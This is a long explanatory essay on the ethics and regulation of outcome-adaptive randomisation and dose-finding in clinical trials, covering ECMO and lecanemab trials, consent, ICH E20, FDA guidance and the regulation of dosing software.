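All eleven babies on ECMO survived, and the one baby on conventional treatment died. If all survival rates were equally likely beforehand, these results give a 99% chance that ECMO is better. Sokolova and colleagues consider this a strong conclusion and find that it holds under all the starting assumptions they tried. Yet if the treatments were equally good and one of the twelve babies was going to die anyway, there was a one in twelve chance that that baby would be the one given conventional treatment. Many doctors were unwilling to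 change their practice on the basis of one death.

Investigators in Boston ran a second trial, in which 4 of 10 babies died on conventional treatment and none of 9 on ECMO. In a British trial published in 1996, 54 of 92 babies died on conventional treatment and 30 of 93 on ECMO. The Michigan result had been right, but because so few people believed it, later investigators assigned another 102 babies to the worse treatment, and 58 of them died. A less extreme rule might have avoided this. Robertson and colleagues mention a later trial of fluoxetine that used the same urn but began with a period of ordinary randomisation, so that neither group would be tiny.

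### Hey and Kimmelman's objection and the replies

The usual ethical justification for assigning treatments by chance is *equipoise*, meaning that experts are uncertain or disagree about which treatment is better. Advocates of adaptive allocation say that adjusting the odds in response to new evidence means fewer participants receive worse care. In *Are outcome-adaptive allocation trials ethical?* (2015), Spencer Hey and Jonathan Kimmelman argued that this advantage disappears, at least in two-arm trials and in early research. Sim (2019), in *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, reports several of their reasons. Needing more participants makes a trial less efficient, which is an ethical problem. Patients who are very ill cannot wait to enrol until the odds improve. People who expect treatment chosen for their own needs will be most mistaken if they are assigned to the arm that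 is doing worse.

The journal published six replies, and their authors did not all take the same side. Sim's account attributes these points to five of them:

- J. Jack Lee objected that a fixed ratio ignores accumulating information that matters to participants' welfare.
- Donald Berry pointed out that when a trial studies both safety and efficacy, a 4:1 ratio can require fewer participants than 1:1.
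- Steven Joffe and Susan Ellenberg warned that a larger adaptive trial may give the inferior treatment to more people, even if it gives it to a smaller proportion. Participants who learn that they are in the disfavoured arm may also drop out.
- Marc Buyse noted that the final result may contradict the direction in which the odds moved.
- Edward Korn and Boris Freidlin observed that if the treatments turn out to be equally good, it hardly matters who received which.

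The sixth reply came from Scott Saxman, who argued in a separate article that equipoise ends as soon as the first results change the odds.

The argument about how many people receive the worse treatment depends on the design. In the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, both adaptive designs gave the worse treatment to fewer people than equal randomisation did. Berry's point supports unequal allocation odds but, as Sim says, not odds that change during the trial.

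The statistician Richard Royall had already taken Saxman's argument from principle further. He reasoned that if the evidence is good enough to reduce a patient's chance of receiving B, it is good enough to give her A with certainty. In *Rejoinder*, Baas, Pin and colleagues (2026) answer Colin Begg's similar charge that response-adaptive randomisation is "explicitly unethical". They reply that equipoise never required a 50–50 split of opinion. They argue that if 40% of experts would prescribe B to every such patient in ordinary practice, it cannot be wrong to give a participant some chance of receiving it.

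This is a good answer to Royall and Begg, because early results seldom convince every reasonable expert. But it shows only that unequal odds are permissible. Sim asks why investigators should change the odds if the old ones were also acceptable. The best reason is that more participants will probably do well, which benefits participants as a group, though no individual can count on benefiting.

How much that benefit should count depends on how many people have the disease. In the 200-person simulation, Thompson sampling added five successes. Suppose it also made the trial two percentage points more likely to lead doctors to the worse treatment. Future patients would then lose an average of 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002 successes each, which would cancel the gain after 2,500 patients. Reaching that number would take more than 60 years for a childhood cancer with 40 new cases a year, but days for heart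 disease.

In *Adaptive versus fixed designs in confirmatory clinical trials*, Baas, Pin and colleagues (2026) say investigators should justify an adaptive or a fixed design by the value of the information, the avoidable harm to participants and the use of scarce resources. They list substantial time trends among the reasons not to adapt.

### Earlier and later participants

If two treatments have response rates of 60% and 40%, a participant who enrols when allocation is equal has a 50% chance of responding. Her chance would be 56% if allocation favoured the better treatment by 80 to 20, and 59% at 95 to 5. Someone who enrols late is therefore more likely to respond than someone equally ill who enrolled early, partly because of the early participants' outcomes.

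One defence is that the same rule applies to everybody, using the evidence available at the time. Another, from the statistician Christopher Palmer, is that later patients always receive better treatment than earlier ones as medicine progresses. Sim finds neither defence satisfactory. Investigators choose how a trial distributes its benefits, whereas nobody chooses when medical progress happens. Investigators therefore need to justify the resulting distribution as well as the procedure.

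Early participants are no worse off than they would be with fixed equal odds, however, because they have a 50% chance of A either way. Giving late participants the same odds would make the trial more equal without helping anyone who enrolled early. The complaint has more force if early participants joined because they expected favourable odds, if the adaptive design makes the trial larger, or if some patients can time their enrolment. A person with a stable condition and a well-informed doctor may wait six months for better odds, while someone who is deteriorating has to accept the current odds.

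Participants who enrol late and receive the worse-performing treatment have a different grievance. The evidence against that treatment may already be strong, and the investigators need to explain why the evidence justified reducing the chance of assignment to 5% but not stopping assignment altogether. They can do this by pointing to a stopping rule written before the trial.

### Better at what?

The outcome used to adjust the odds of receiving each treatment has to appear quickly. I-SPY 2 tests drugs for early breast cancer in a *platform trial*, which keeps running while investigators add and remove treatments. Its outcome is whether invasive cancer has disappeared from the breast and lymph nodes by the time of surgery. The trial sorts tumours into subtypes and adjusts the odds within each one. A drug "graduates" when it has at least an 85% predicted chance of success in a 300-patient phase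 III trial in some group of patients. Sokolova and colleagues count nine graduates among 23 arms.

One regimen combined the drugs veliparib and carboplatin with standard chemotherapy. The investigators assigned 72 women to the combination and 44 to standard treatment over the same period. Among women with triple-negative cancers, which lack the three usual drug targets, the estimated rate of complete response was 51% with the combination and 26% without it. The combination was also more toxic, but toxicity did not affect a woman's odds of being assigned to it.

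The phase III trial BrighTNess later separated the effects of the two drugs in 634 women. The response rate was 53% with both drugs, 58% with carboplatin alone and 31% with neither, so veliparib appeared to add nothing. Equal randomisation in I-SPY 2 would not have revealed this, because the trial had no arm with carboplatin alone, and its adaptive randomisation could favour only the combination.

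Adapting allocation to tumour response can also work against a participant's own preferences. Suppose treatment R shrinks tumours in 60% of patients and causes lasting fatigue in 50%, while treatment T shrinks tumours in 50% and causes lasting fatigue in 10%. If 50 people have taken each treatment and the results match these rates, Thompson sampling based on tumour response has about an 84% chance of assigning the next participant to R.

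A woman might consider one case of fatigue as bad as losing *w* tumour responses. R is then worth 0.60 − 0.50*w* to her and T is worth 0.50 − 0.10*w*, so she would prefer T if *w* is above 0.25. Equal randomisation would have given her a 50% chance of receiving T, but the adaptive trial gives her a 16% chance, and the investigators may have told her that the odds were moving towards the better treatment.

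Adapting allocation to a score that includes fatigue would help patients who weigh the outcomes much as the score does. Equal allocation odds are easier to defend when reasonable patients would disagree about which treatment is better. Shifting the odds makes most sense when one treatment is ahead on an outcome that nearly everyone puts first, such as survival in a sick newborn.

### What participants should know about the odds

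*Understanding how the informed consent process influences the decision to participate* (Yada, Samawi and colleagues, 2026) screened 1,085 articles and found only four studies of consent to adaptive platform trials or similar designs. One asked 418 emergency department patients whether they would join a hypothetical stroke trial. About 67% agreed when allocation was adaptive and 55% when it was fixed. The two groups rated their own understanding about equally, but significantly fewer people in the adaptive group could identify how the trial would assign treatments. Adaptive allocation may therefore attract participants who misunderstand it.

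Many people misunderstand even ordinary randomisation. In one experiment in *Experimenting with modifications to consent forms in comparative effectiveness research*, 68% of those who read a standard form knew that a computer would assign treatments at random, while 22% thought a doctor would choose what was best for each patient. Across the study, 94% of people who misunderstood both the assignment and the purpose of the trial were willing to enrol a family member, compared with 65% of those who understood both.

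This mistake is called the *therapeutic misconception*. Sim expects adaptive odds to make it worse, because a participant may think the computer is adjusting her odds to suit her own needs when the adjustments are based on other people's results.

Patients who have helped to write consent forms have disagreed about whether to mention adaptive randomisation. In one study that Yada and colleagues describe, patients and carers chose to tell people that those who join later "have a better chance of getting a better treatment". In another, advisers to a stroke trial left adaptive randomisation out of the form because they worried that explaining it would take too long in an emergency and might exaggerate the benefit, though they thought staff should explain it later. The first wording is too confident, since the odds can shift towards the worse treatment and "better" may refer to an outcome that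 isn't the patient's main concern. Canada's research ethics policy mentions the further risk that adaptive odds may steer people towards treatments whose side effects take longer to appear.

Sim argues that investigators should tell both new and existing participants when the odds of being assigned to each treatment change, because results persuasive enough to change the odds are persuasive enough to share. But anyone who knows the current odds can tell which treatment is ahead. Participants in the other arm may then leave the trial or rate their symptoms differently, and doctors may delay enrolling patients until the odds improve.

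A reasonable compromise is to explain the rule without publishing the latest odds. A consent form could state that chance decides each assignment, that the odds start equal and may shift as far as 90 to 10, and that early trends can be wrong. It should also name the outcome that changes the odds and any important outcomes that do not. In the example of R and T, it would say that the odds depend on tumour shrinkage but not on fatigue. Staff can check understanding by asking, "Who or what will decide which treatment you get?" If the trial produces evidence that would change a reasonable person's decision to stay, participants should hear about it even if this damages the trial.

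### Lecanemab and the carriers of APOE4

Lecanemab is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. It can cause brain swelling, which usually shows only on scans but is occasionally serious. People with the APOE4 gene variant are more likely to develop both Alzheimer's disease and this side effect.

The phase II trial compared five dosing schedules with placebo. The investigators assigned the first 196 participants in fixed proportions, 56 to placebo and 28 to each schedule. They then reviewed the results after about every 50 participants and shifted assignment towards the schedule most likely to be the smallest that gave at least 90% of the maximum effect. The outcome was a score for thinking, memory and daily functioning after a year, and a statistical model predicted it from earlier visits.

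In 2014, regulators asked the investigators to stop assigning APOE4 carriers to the highest dose, 10 mg/kg every two weeks. Carriers who had taken it for six months or less also had to stop. About 70% of the people in the trial were carriers, so most new participants could no longer receive that dose, however promising it looked. Many received 10 mg/kg once a month instead.

| Group | Participants | APOE4 carriers |
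|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 245 | 71% |
| 10 mg/kg monthly | 253 | 89% |
| 10 mg/kg every two weeks | 161 | 30% |

The three lower doses had 195 participants in total. After a year, there was a 64% probability that the highest dose slowed decline by at least 25% compared with placebo, below the trial's 80% target. After 18 months, decline on the main score was 27% to 30% slower than with placebo. But the highest-dose group had far fewer carriers than the placebo group, so the gene could have accounted for part of any difference. The adaptive odds directed participants away from weak doses, as intended, but the restriction made the most important comparison harder to interpret.

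Clarity AD, a phase III trial, then assigned 1,795 participants to the highest dose or placebo with equal probability. Treated participants declined 27% more slowly than the placebo group on a standard dementia scale. Scans showed brain swelling in about 5% of treated participants without the variant, 11% of those with one copy and 33% of those with two.

### Limits that people have to set

An algorithm can estimate that a third of people with two copies of APOE4 will have brain swelling, but people have to decide whether that risk is acceptable. The 2014 restriction treated all carriers alike, although later figures show that the risk with one copy is much closer to the risk with none than with two. With those figures, a committee might have barred only people with two copies.

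*Fair sharing of risk between groups.* The restriction protected carriers from swelling but left them with less evidence. Only about 49 carriers took the highest dose in the phase II trial, compared with about 112 non-carriers, even though carriers make up most of the patients who might want the drug. A trial can also protect a group too little, because a good average result can hide harm to a small group, as it can with toxicity limits. Investigators can calculate separate odds for each group and guarantee it a minimum share of every arm that is safe enough for its members. They still have to decide how many extra participants to enrol for the sake of fairness.

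A participant may decline to join, refuse the treatment she is assigned or leave later, without losing her ordinary care. She normally cannot demand the other treatment, because letting participants choose would defeat the randomisation, but she may be able to get it outside the trial. I-SPY 2 asks women to consent again once they know their assignment. The Boston ECMO investigators asked for consent only from parents whose babies were to receive ECMO, so the parents of the other babies had no chance to refuse.

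The way investigators count refusals can also affect allocation. Suppose they assign 50 people to each of two treatments, and 15 refuse the first because it requires weekly infusions. Of the 35 who accept it, 21 (60%) respond, compared with 25 of 50 (50%) on the second. If the software drops the people who refused, the first treatment leads by ten percentage points and the software assigns more people to it. If the investigators instead count everyone they assigned, and 5 of the 15 who refused respond to ordinary care, the first treatment's response rate is 26 of 50 (52%) and its lead is two points.

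## Meeting the rules for adaptive trials and dosing software

An algorithm that assigns doses to trial participants is part of the trial's design, and regulators review it together with the protocol. Software that chooses doses for patients in ordinary care is usually a medical device, and its developer needs permission to sell it.

The invented cancer tablet could lead to both kinds of review. In the US, a company that wants to test it on people sends the FDA an investigational new drug application (IND), which contains the protocol, including the rule for moving between 50, 100 and 200 mg. The trial may begin after 30 days if the FDA doesn't object and an ethics committee approves it. The dosing rule doesn't need a separate licence. If the company later offers an app that tells patients to drop from 100 mg to 50 mg after a week of diarrhoea, the app is probably a device, even if it uses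 the same formulas. A trial that tests whether dosing software works may also have to follow the rules for experimental devices.

### Fixing the adaptations in advance

In June 2025 the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards, released a draft guideline on adaptive trials. It is available in the US as the FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025). The guideline mainly concerns confirmatory trials, which are late-stage trials meant to establish that a treatment works. It covers only changes that the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) plans before the trial starts and bases on participants' interim results. It does not cover changes that a safety committee proposes after an unexpected result.

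Under E20, sponsors state in advance what may change, when they will analyse interim results, what rule will guide the decision and how they will analyse the final data. They also explain why they need to adapt the trial. ICH wants adaptations in confirmatory trials to be few and simple, and it does not accept these trials as a replacement for proper dose-ranging. A confirmatory trial can reasonably start with two doses and drop one halfway through, but both doses may be wrong if nobody has tested a wider range beforehand.

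ICH is more flexible about exploratory trials, because later trials will check their findings. For dose escalation, ICH lets the protocol describe general principles instead of an exact rule, so that investigators can weigh the model's recommendation against other information, such as toxicities that do not qualify as dose-limiting. Investigators can therefore hold the dose because participants are exhausted, even if the algorithm has no data on exhaustion.

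### Controlling errors when the plan can change

Repeated analysis makes a Type I error more likely. If investigators test an ineffective drug at the usual 5% level once halfway through a trial and again at the end, the chance of at least one false positive is 8.3%. With five equally spaced analyses, it is 14.2%. For two analyses, investigators can bring the overall chance back to 5% by requiring a *p* value below about 0.029 each time. In E20, ICH warns that changing the sample size based on the interim result can more than double the Type I error if the final analysis ignores the change.

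Choosing the better-looking dose also exaggerates its benefit. Suppose two doses each have a true response rate of 50%, and 50 participants take each one. The observed rate for the dose with more responses will average 54%. If another 50 participants then take that dose, its combined rate will average 52%, still two percentage points too high. ICH asks sponsors to estimate this bias and to use methods that reduce it where they exist.

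Stopping early for success saves time but leaves less safety data. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 200, investigators have a 63% chance of seeing at least one case among 200 treated participants and a 39% chance among 100. ICH therefore expects sponsors to show that even a trial that stops at the first opportunity will have enough participants and follow-up to assess harm.

Fixed rules can also lead to bad decisions. For example, a plan might select whichever of two doses shrinks more tumours, but the interim results might show similar shrinkage at both doses and an unexpected heart problem at the higher one. ICH generally recommends statistical methods that remain valid if the monitoring committee departs from the planned rule for such a reason. The protocol should list the factors that could justify a departure. If the chosen method works only when everyone follows the rule, the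 protocol must also include that limitation.

One such method gives each stage of the trial a weight in advance. Suppose the sponsor plans two equal stages. Each produces a z-score, the observed effect divided by its standard error. The drug passes if

(*z*₁ + *z*₂) ÷ √2 ≥ 1.96.

Scores of 1.0 and 2.0 give a combined score of 2.12, so the drug passes. If the drug has no effect, this test gives a false positive for benefit 2.5% of the time, even if the committee changes the size of the second stage after seeing the first-stage results. Choosing between doses needs a further correction, because an ineffective drug then has two chances to produce a false positive.

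This flexibility makes the trial somewhat less efficient. If the first stage has 100 participants and the committee expands the second from 100 to 300, the fixed weights give each later participant less influence. The test then has about the power of an ordinary trial with 373 participants instead of 400. The European drug industry federation, EFPIA, warns in EMA's *Overview of comments received* (2026) that allowing departures from the rule may require such conservative analysis that an adaptive design loses its advantage. In this example, the loss is small compared with the value of being able to reject a dose that damages the heart.

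In trials with long follow-up, if a committee uses participants' early symptom scores to change the trial and then counts the same people's later outcomes in the final test, the two stages are no longer independent. False positives can then become more common. A sponsor who wants early patient-reported outcomes to influence the dose should therefore plan for this dependence from the start.

### What a simulation report should contain

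When no formula gives a design's error rates, the sponsor has to estimate them by simulation. E20 calls for a report that covers, among other things:

- the questions the simulations are meant to answer;
- the designs compared, including a familiar benchmark such as a non-adaptive trial;
- the assumptions in each scenario and the clinical evidence for them;
- the number of simulated trials and how the software generated the data;
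- the code, if the sponsor wrote its own, with enough instructions to run it again;
- a few individual simulated trials, described from start to finish;
- the limits of the results.

ICH suggests that 100,000 or more simulated trials per scenario may be necessary for estimating Type I error. If the true rate is 5%, an estimate from 100,000 trials will usually fall between 4.9% and 5.1%. With 2,000 trials, the number that Hall and colleagues used to compare dose-finding scores, the estimate could be 4% or 6%. Two thousand trials are enough to distinguish a design that picks the right dose 29% of the time from one that picks it 55% of the time, but too few to show that a confirmatory trial controls Type I error.

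Running more simulations does not correct a bad assumption. ICH acknowledges that nobody can simulate every set of conditions under which a drug has no benefit, and it expects extra justification for designs that depend on simulation. Reviewers of a dose-finding trial should ask whether any simulated scenario includes toxicities that appear after the observation window. ICH's standard list of results to report includes power, sample size, duration and the accuracy of estimates. Sponsors could also report months of fatigue per participant, which ICH does not ask for.

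### Who may see the interim results

When investigators learn which treatment is ahead, they may behave differently, and no statistical method can fully correct for this. E20 therefore assigns the review of interim results to an independent data monitoring committee. A separate group of statisticians, ideally from outside the sponsor, prepares the analysis. The committee then recommends a change, usually without showing the sponsor the results behind it.

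A change in sample size can reveal the interim result. If the rule converts each possible interim effect into a different sample size, and the company announces that the trial will enrol 412 people, anyone who knows the formula can calculate the effect. The announcement reveals much less if the rule allows only 300, 400 or 500 participants. Sponsors can also keep the exact formula in a confidential document.

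ICH wants consent forms to cover possible adaptations and participants to understand the reasons for them. This is compatible with telling participants how allocation odds can shift but not publishing the current odds.

### Objections to shifting the allocation odds

ICH does not rule out response-adaptive randomisation, but asks sponsors to deal with several problems first. E20 describes the risk of false positives from time trends as "perhaps most concerning". ICH accepts that the method can expose fewer participants to an inferior treatment, but largely leaves aside the ethical dispute about changing participants' odds of receiving each treatment.

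Another objection, which directly concerns patients' values, is that if the odds depend only on efficacy, the trial may collect too little information about a treatment that is somewhat less effective but has a better balance of benefit and risk. Treatment T from the earlier example is of this kind, since it shrank somewhat fewer tumours than treatment R but caused far less fatigue. In a trial of 300 people, equal allocation would put 150 on T, but only 60 would take it if the algorithm favoured R by 80 to 20 throughout.

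If nobody on T has serious liver damage, investigators can rule out a true rate above 2.0% with 95% confidence when 150 participants take T, but only a rate above 4.9% when 60 do. A regulator might reasonably hesitate to approve T based on only 60 participants, and patients who would have preferred it could lose the option. Assigning a minimum share of participants to every arm would reduce this problem.

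ICH suggests limiting false positives by changing the odds only once or a few times and combining the stages with weights fixed in advance. Analysts can also use a *re-randomisation test*, which repeats the allocation many times on a computer to see how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. ICH notes that a trial analysed this way may have less power than one with fixed odds. ICH also discourages rules that determine the next treatment with certainty, such as always repeating a treatment after a success, because staff can predict what the next participant will receive.

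### E20's status and industry's complaints

E20 still appears to be a draft in early December 2026. The guideline the ICH Assembly adopted as final in June was an annex on good clinical practice, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals*. In August, EMA's *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials* still invited suggestions for the section on Bayesian methods. The Assembly was scheduled to meet again on 17 and 18 November, and RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon* describes an ICH announcement on the 19th that a different guideline, on drug stability, had passed. Until ICH adopts a final E20, existing regional guidance stays in force, which in the US means the FDA's 2019 guidance on adaptive designs.

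The European Medicines Agency (EMA) received 22 sets of comments on the draft, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*. Most of the organisations she quotes welcomed a common standard. Their main complaint was that sponsors would have to justify an adaptive design repeatedly but would face fewer questions about a fixed one.

EFPIA argues in its comments to EMA that fixed trials carry risks too. Without an interim analysis, a company may learn only at the end that it should have stopped a useless treatment a year earlier. EFPIA objects that the draft treats every adaptive design as unfamiliar, although statisticians understand some very well, such as trials with a few planned opportunities to stop. It is also surprised that the draft does not discuss missing data as a factor in choosing a design. That omission matters if the sickest patients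 leave their questionnaires blank just before a committee chooses the dose.

EFPIA is right that regulators should compare both kinds of design by the same standards, but some adaptive designs need closer review than others. A trial with one planned chance to stop needs much less explanation than one in which an algorithm changes the dose, the sample size and the allocation odds. ACRO, which represents contract research organisations, suggests matching the amount of comparison to the extent of the adaptation, partly because smaller companies cannot afford to simulate every alternative. This seems a sensible compromise. Eglovitch reports that ACRO also asked ICH to consider how its principles apply to machine learning.

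### Bayesian methods and accepted designs

A Bayesian analysis combines the trial's data with a *prior*, a description of what was plausible beforehand. ICH's members have not fully agreed on the part of E20 that covers these analyses. The draft applies ordinary standards when a sponsor uses Bayesian calculations only to guide interim decisions and then tests the result in the usual way. It requires more when the prior includes data from outside the trial.

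For example, 20 of 100 patients on standard care might have responded in an earlier study. If care has since improved and 20 of 50 control patients respond in the new trial, pooling the two groups gives a control response rate of 27%. A new drug with a 40% response rate would then seem 13 points better than standard care, even though the current controls responded at the same rate. ICH wants sponsors to justify their choice of outside data, plan for conflicts between those data and the trial's own, and show the result without borrowing. EFPIA objects that the draft conflates Bayesian analysis with borrowing outside data, since most Bayesian trials use little of it.

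The FDA published draft guidance on Bayesian methods for drug trials in January 2026. Sponsors can set the threshold for success so that Type I error stays at the usual level. If the agency agrees, they can instead justify the threshold in other ways, such as by weighing the consequences of a wrong decision. This might allow sponsors to include patients' values in a confirmatory analysis, but they would have to state and defend the weights.

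Regulators have also accepted a few specific designs. In 2021 the FDA designated BOIN as "fit for purpose" for finding a maximum tolerated dose from toxicity counts. MCP-Mod compares several possible dose-response curves in a phase II trial. The EMA gave it a favourable opinion in 2014, and the FDA designated it "fit for purpose" in 2016. A sponsor who uses one of these designs can spend less time defending the method. But the designation doesn't show that 30% is the right toxicity target or that 28 days is a long enough window for a particular drug.

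### How the FDA wants companies to choose cancer doses

The FDA's cancer centre began Project Optimus in 2021 to move companies away from automatically developing the maximum tolerated dose. The agency's dosage guidance, which it lists as final since August 2024, recommends comparing several doses in a randomised trial, with each group taking a different dose. The trial should be large enough to assess activity and safety at each dose, but need not prove that one dose is better.

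Suppose a trial assigns 40 patients to each of two doses, and about half of each group responds. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in response rates extends about 22 percentage points either way. Such a trial can detect a large loss of benefit or a large gain in tolerability. Within those margins, somebody still has to decide how much uncertainty about tumour response to accept in exchange for fewer side effects.

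The US National Cancer Institute warned that the draft would lead companies to enrol many more patients at several doses before anyone knew whether the drug worked, according to Citeline's *US FDA Cancer Drug Dosage Optimization Guidance Will Increase Exposure To Ineffective*. If each dose comparison adds 60 patients and nine in ten drugs later fail, 540 of the 600 patients added by ten comparisons would have helped refine the dose of a failed drug. Industry groups wanted more flexibility and doubted that patient-reported outcomes were useful so early.

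Citeline's *Cancer Drug Dosage Optimization Starts With US FDA Meetings Early In Development* reports that the FDA kept the randomised comparison in the final version but urged companies to seek advice on their own drug early. According to Citeline's *Slow Down To Speed Up*, FDA officials have also argued that slower early studies need not delay approval, because they can raise the chance of success later, but sponsors were still very wary.

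The Institute's objection is strongest against comparing doses of a drug that has shown no activity. It is much weaker once some tumours have shrunk, because delaying the comparison then shifts the burden to patients who take the approved dose, as happened with sotorasib. A sensible approach is to look for signs of activity in small groups and, if they appear, randomise patients between two or three doses, stopping a dose early if it is clearly worse.

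### The FDA's actions in 2026

In 2026 the FDA announced several changes under Operation TrialBlazer, a government initiative to speed up drug trials. One pilot lets selected companies submit parts of an IND as they finish them. The changes most relevant to dosing are still drafts.

One FDA draft guidance on the first dose in humans describes how to use a mathematical model of the body to find the smallest dose likely to have any biological effect. AABB's *FDA Releases Three Draft Guidances on Drug and Biologic Development* (2026) reports that the FDA considers this approach especially useful for drugs that might activate T cells or cause a massive release of immune signals, as TGN1412 did.

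A very simple version of such a calculation assumes that an antibody at concentration *C* occupies *C* ÷ (*C* + 2) of its targets. A concentration of 20 then occupies 91% of them, which is dangerous for a first dose if the antibody is a powerful stimulant. Occupying only 10% requires a concentration of 0.22, and so a dose about 90 times smaller. The models in the FDA's draft include much more biology, and recommendations based on them depend on whether that biology is right.

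In November the FDA published *Early-Phase IND Protocol Recommendations for Solid Tumors* (2026), draft guidance for trials of drugs with little or no previous use in people. It covers eligibility, dose escalation, consent and sample collection, and comments are due by 11 January 2027, according to The Priority Review's *FDA draft guidance sets out how early-phase solid tumor protocols should handle* (2026). The draft is worth reading alongside the dosage guidance when planning such a trial, but companies do not have to follow either one.

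Another revised draft clarifies when a company can rely on one rigorous late-stage trial plus confirmatory evidence, instead of two trials. If an ineffective drug has a 1 in 40 chance of a false positive in each trial, it has a 1 in 1,600 chance of false positives in two independent trials. With a single trial, more depends on the confirmatory evidence and on whether adaptations distorted the trial's result. The FDA also revised its draft on *master protocols*, which let investigators study several drugs or diseases within one trial structure, as I-SPY 2 does.

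### Dosing software as a medical device

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes. Most Class I devices, such as bandages, need only general controls. Class II devices must also meet special requirements for their type. Class III devices carry the most risk, and manufacturers usually must prove each one safe and effective before selling it.

When the FDA authorised Control-IQ in December 2019, it created a class II category called the *interoperable automated glycemic controller*. The category covers software that calculates drug doses from glucose and other measurements and commands a connected pump to deliver them. Developers have to provide clinical data, test whether people can use the software safely and show that it communicates reliably with sensors and pumps. They can bring a later product to the US market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already there.

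This category is for glucose control, so it would not cover an app for the invented cancer tablet. It is also a weak scientific precedent, because the effects of insulin can be measured much sooner than those of most cancer drugs. A developer would need a suitable precedent, a new category or full class III approval.

US law exempts some software that only advises clinicians. Among other conditions, the clinician must be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation. A program that displays a published dosing table and the patient's blood count might qualify, but a neural network that recommends 73 mg without a reason a doctor can check probably would not. Software that gives dosing advice directly to patients doesn't qualify.

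### Learning after approval

Dosing software can use a fixed rule to adjust its settings for one patient, or developers can use many patients' data to change the rule itself. The iLet, an automated insulin system that the FDA cleared in 2023, starts with the user's body weight and then adjusts its dosing as it records her glucose. Regulators can test this process before approval because the rule for adjusting the settings stays the same. The iLet is therefore a much better precedent for individual adjustment within tested limits than for a rule that changes whenever new patients' records arrive.

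Since December 2022, US law has allowed developers to change the rule under a *predetermined change control plan*. The developer specifies future changes when it applies for authorisation, and can then make them without a new application if it follows the plan. In its final guidance for AI devices, issued in December 2024, the FDA asks for a description of the changes, the methods for testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Following an executive order of September 2026, the FDA now also uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" for AI on its website, so anyone looking for current guidance may need to search for both terms.

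Suppose a company wants to retrain its dosing software every three months. Under its plan, a new version may go live only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its overdose rate is below 2%. In a test on 1,000 cases, the new version recommends 12 overdoses, a rate of 1.2%. The interval extends to 2.1%, so the version fails. If the rate is the same in 2,000 cases, the interval extends to only 1.8% and the version passes.

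Repeated updates raise a problem similar to repeated analyses in a trial, because each one is another chance to pass a test by luck. If eight versions were proposed over two years, all slightly too dangerous and each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass is 34%. Updates every three months also cannot account for harm that takes six months to appear. The plan should therefore keep dose caps and absolute prohibitions outside the retrained part, limit how far each update can move doses, and describe how to restore the previous version.

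A change control plan suits updates that developers can describe and test in advance, but not an algorithm that changes its policy continuously and tries unusual doses on patients to learn from the results. Using such an algorithm is closer to research, so patients should have the protections of a trial, including consent and independent review. Changing the reward should also require separate approval, because a developer who halves the penalty for fatigue has altered the purpose of treatment, even if the software's measured accuracy improves.

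### Rules in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation is stricter about automated dosing. It puts closed-loop systems, in which a device measures the patient and largely determines the treatment, in class III, the highest class. An insulin system that is class II in the US can therefore be class III in the EU. Software that gives information for treatment decisions is normally class IIa, but it is class IIb if a decision based on it could cause serious deterioration in a patient's health, and class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that recommends chemotherapy doses would probably be class IIb or III. For all three classes, an independent organisation, or notified body, checks the manufacturer's evidence.

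The EU's AI Act adds requirements for AI in devices that need such a check. They include risk management, suitable data, human oversight and records of the system's use. The original law applied them from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year. Developers should therefore confirm the current date.

For systems that continue to learn after sale, the act does not count a change as a substantial modification, which would require a new assessment, if the provider specified it at the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation. As with a US change control plan, the provider can specify only changes it anticipates. Developers of these systems must also reduce the risk of *feedback loops*, in which a system's biased outputs affect the data it learns from. For example, if software rarely recommends high doses for older patients,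 later records will contain little evidence that avoiding those doses was wrong.

### Moves to let AI manage medication

In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic can renew certain prescriptions for chronic conditions. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the system can renew prescriptions in that class without a doctor approving each one. Renewing a prescription differs from choosing a new dose, but the system must still detect when the old dose no longer suits the patient. If it checks only for dangerous symptoms, it may keep renewing a drug that leaves the patient too tired to work.

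The US health research agency ARPA-H announced a more ambitious programme, ADVOCATE, in the same month. It aims to develop AI agents that help manage heart disease, including patients' medication, and to get the agents authorised by the FDA. A second AI system would supervise them after launch. Heart failure is a plausible area to try this, since doctors already raise the doses of several drugs step by step while checking blood pressure, kidney function and potassium. It also involves trade-offs, because a dose that improves survival may leave a patient dizzy every morning.

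A bill introduced in Congress in 2025 would go further and allow AI to qualify as a prescriber if a state permitted it and the FDA had authorised the technology. Permission to prescribe would not show that the software's objective matched what patients wanted, and developers would still need the prospective evidence near the top of Zhao's ladder.

### Where patients' preferences enter

The FDA's device centre published guidance in 2016 on patient preference information, which describes the benefits and risks patients would accept. A 2024 draft extended the guidance to cover a device's whole life. Companies can submit this information voluntarily, and reviewers can consider it alongside the clinical evidence.

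In January 2015 the FDA approved the Maestro, an obesity implant that blocks signals in a nerve between the brain and the stomach. Patients with an active implant lost 8.5 percentage points more of their excess weight than the comparison group, short of the trial's target of 10 points. In deciding to approve the device, the FDA also took into account a survey in which some patients said they would accept the risks of such an implant for the weight loss they could expect. The survey did not determine any individual's treatment, and patients who disliked the trade-off could refuse the implant.

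ICH is preparing a guideline, E22, for similar studies. *Update on ICH Efficacy Guidelines E22 and E23* describes studies that ask patients how much they care about effectiveness, side effects, convenience and other features of treatment. European consultation on the draft closed in April 2026. A common standard could make preference studies easier to use when companies apply for approval in several countries.

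None of these rules requires developers to put patients' preferences into a dosing algorithm's objective. The EU's AI Act comes closest by requiring providers of high-risk systems to document what those systems are designed to optimise. A company could meet that requirement by recording that its software maximises tumour shrinkage and gives fatigue no weight. E20 requires a justification for the adaptation rule, but not one based on patients' values.

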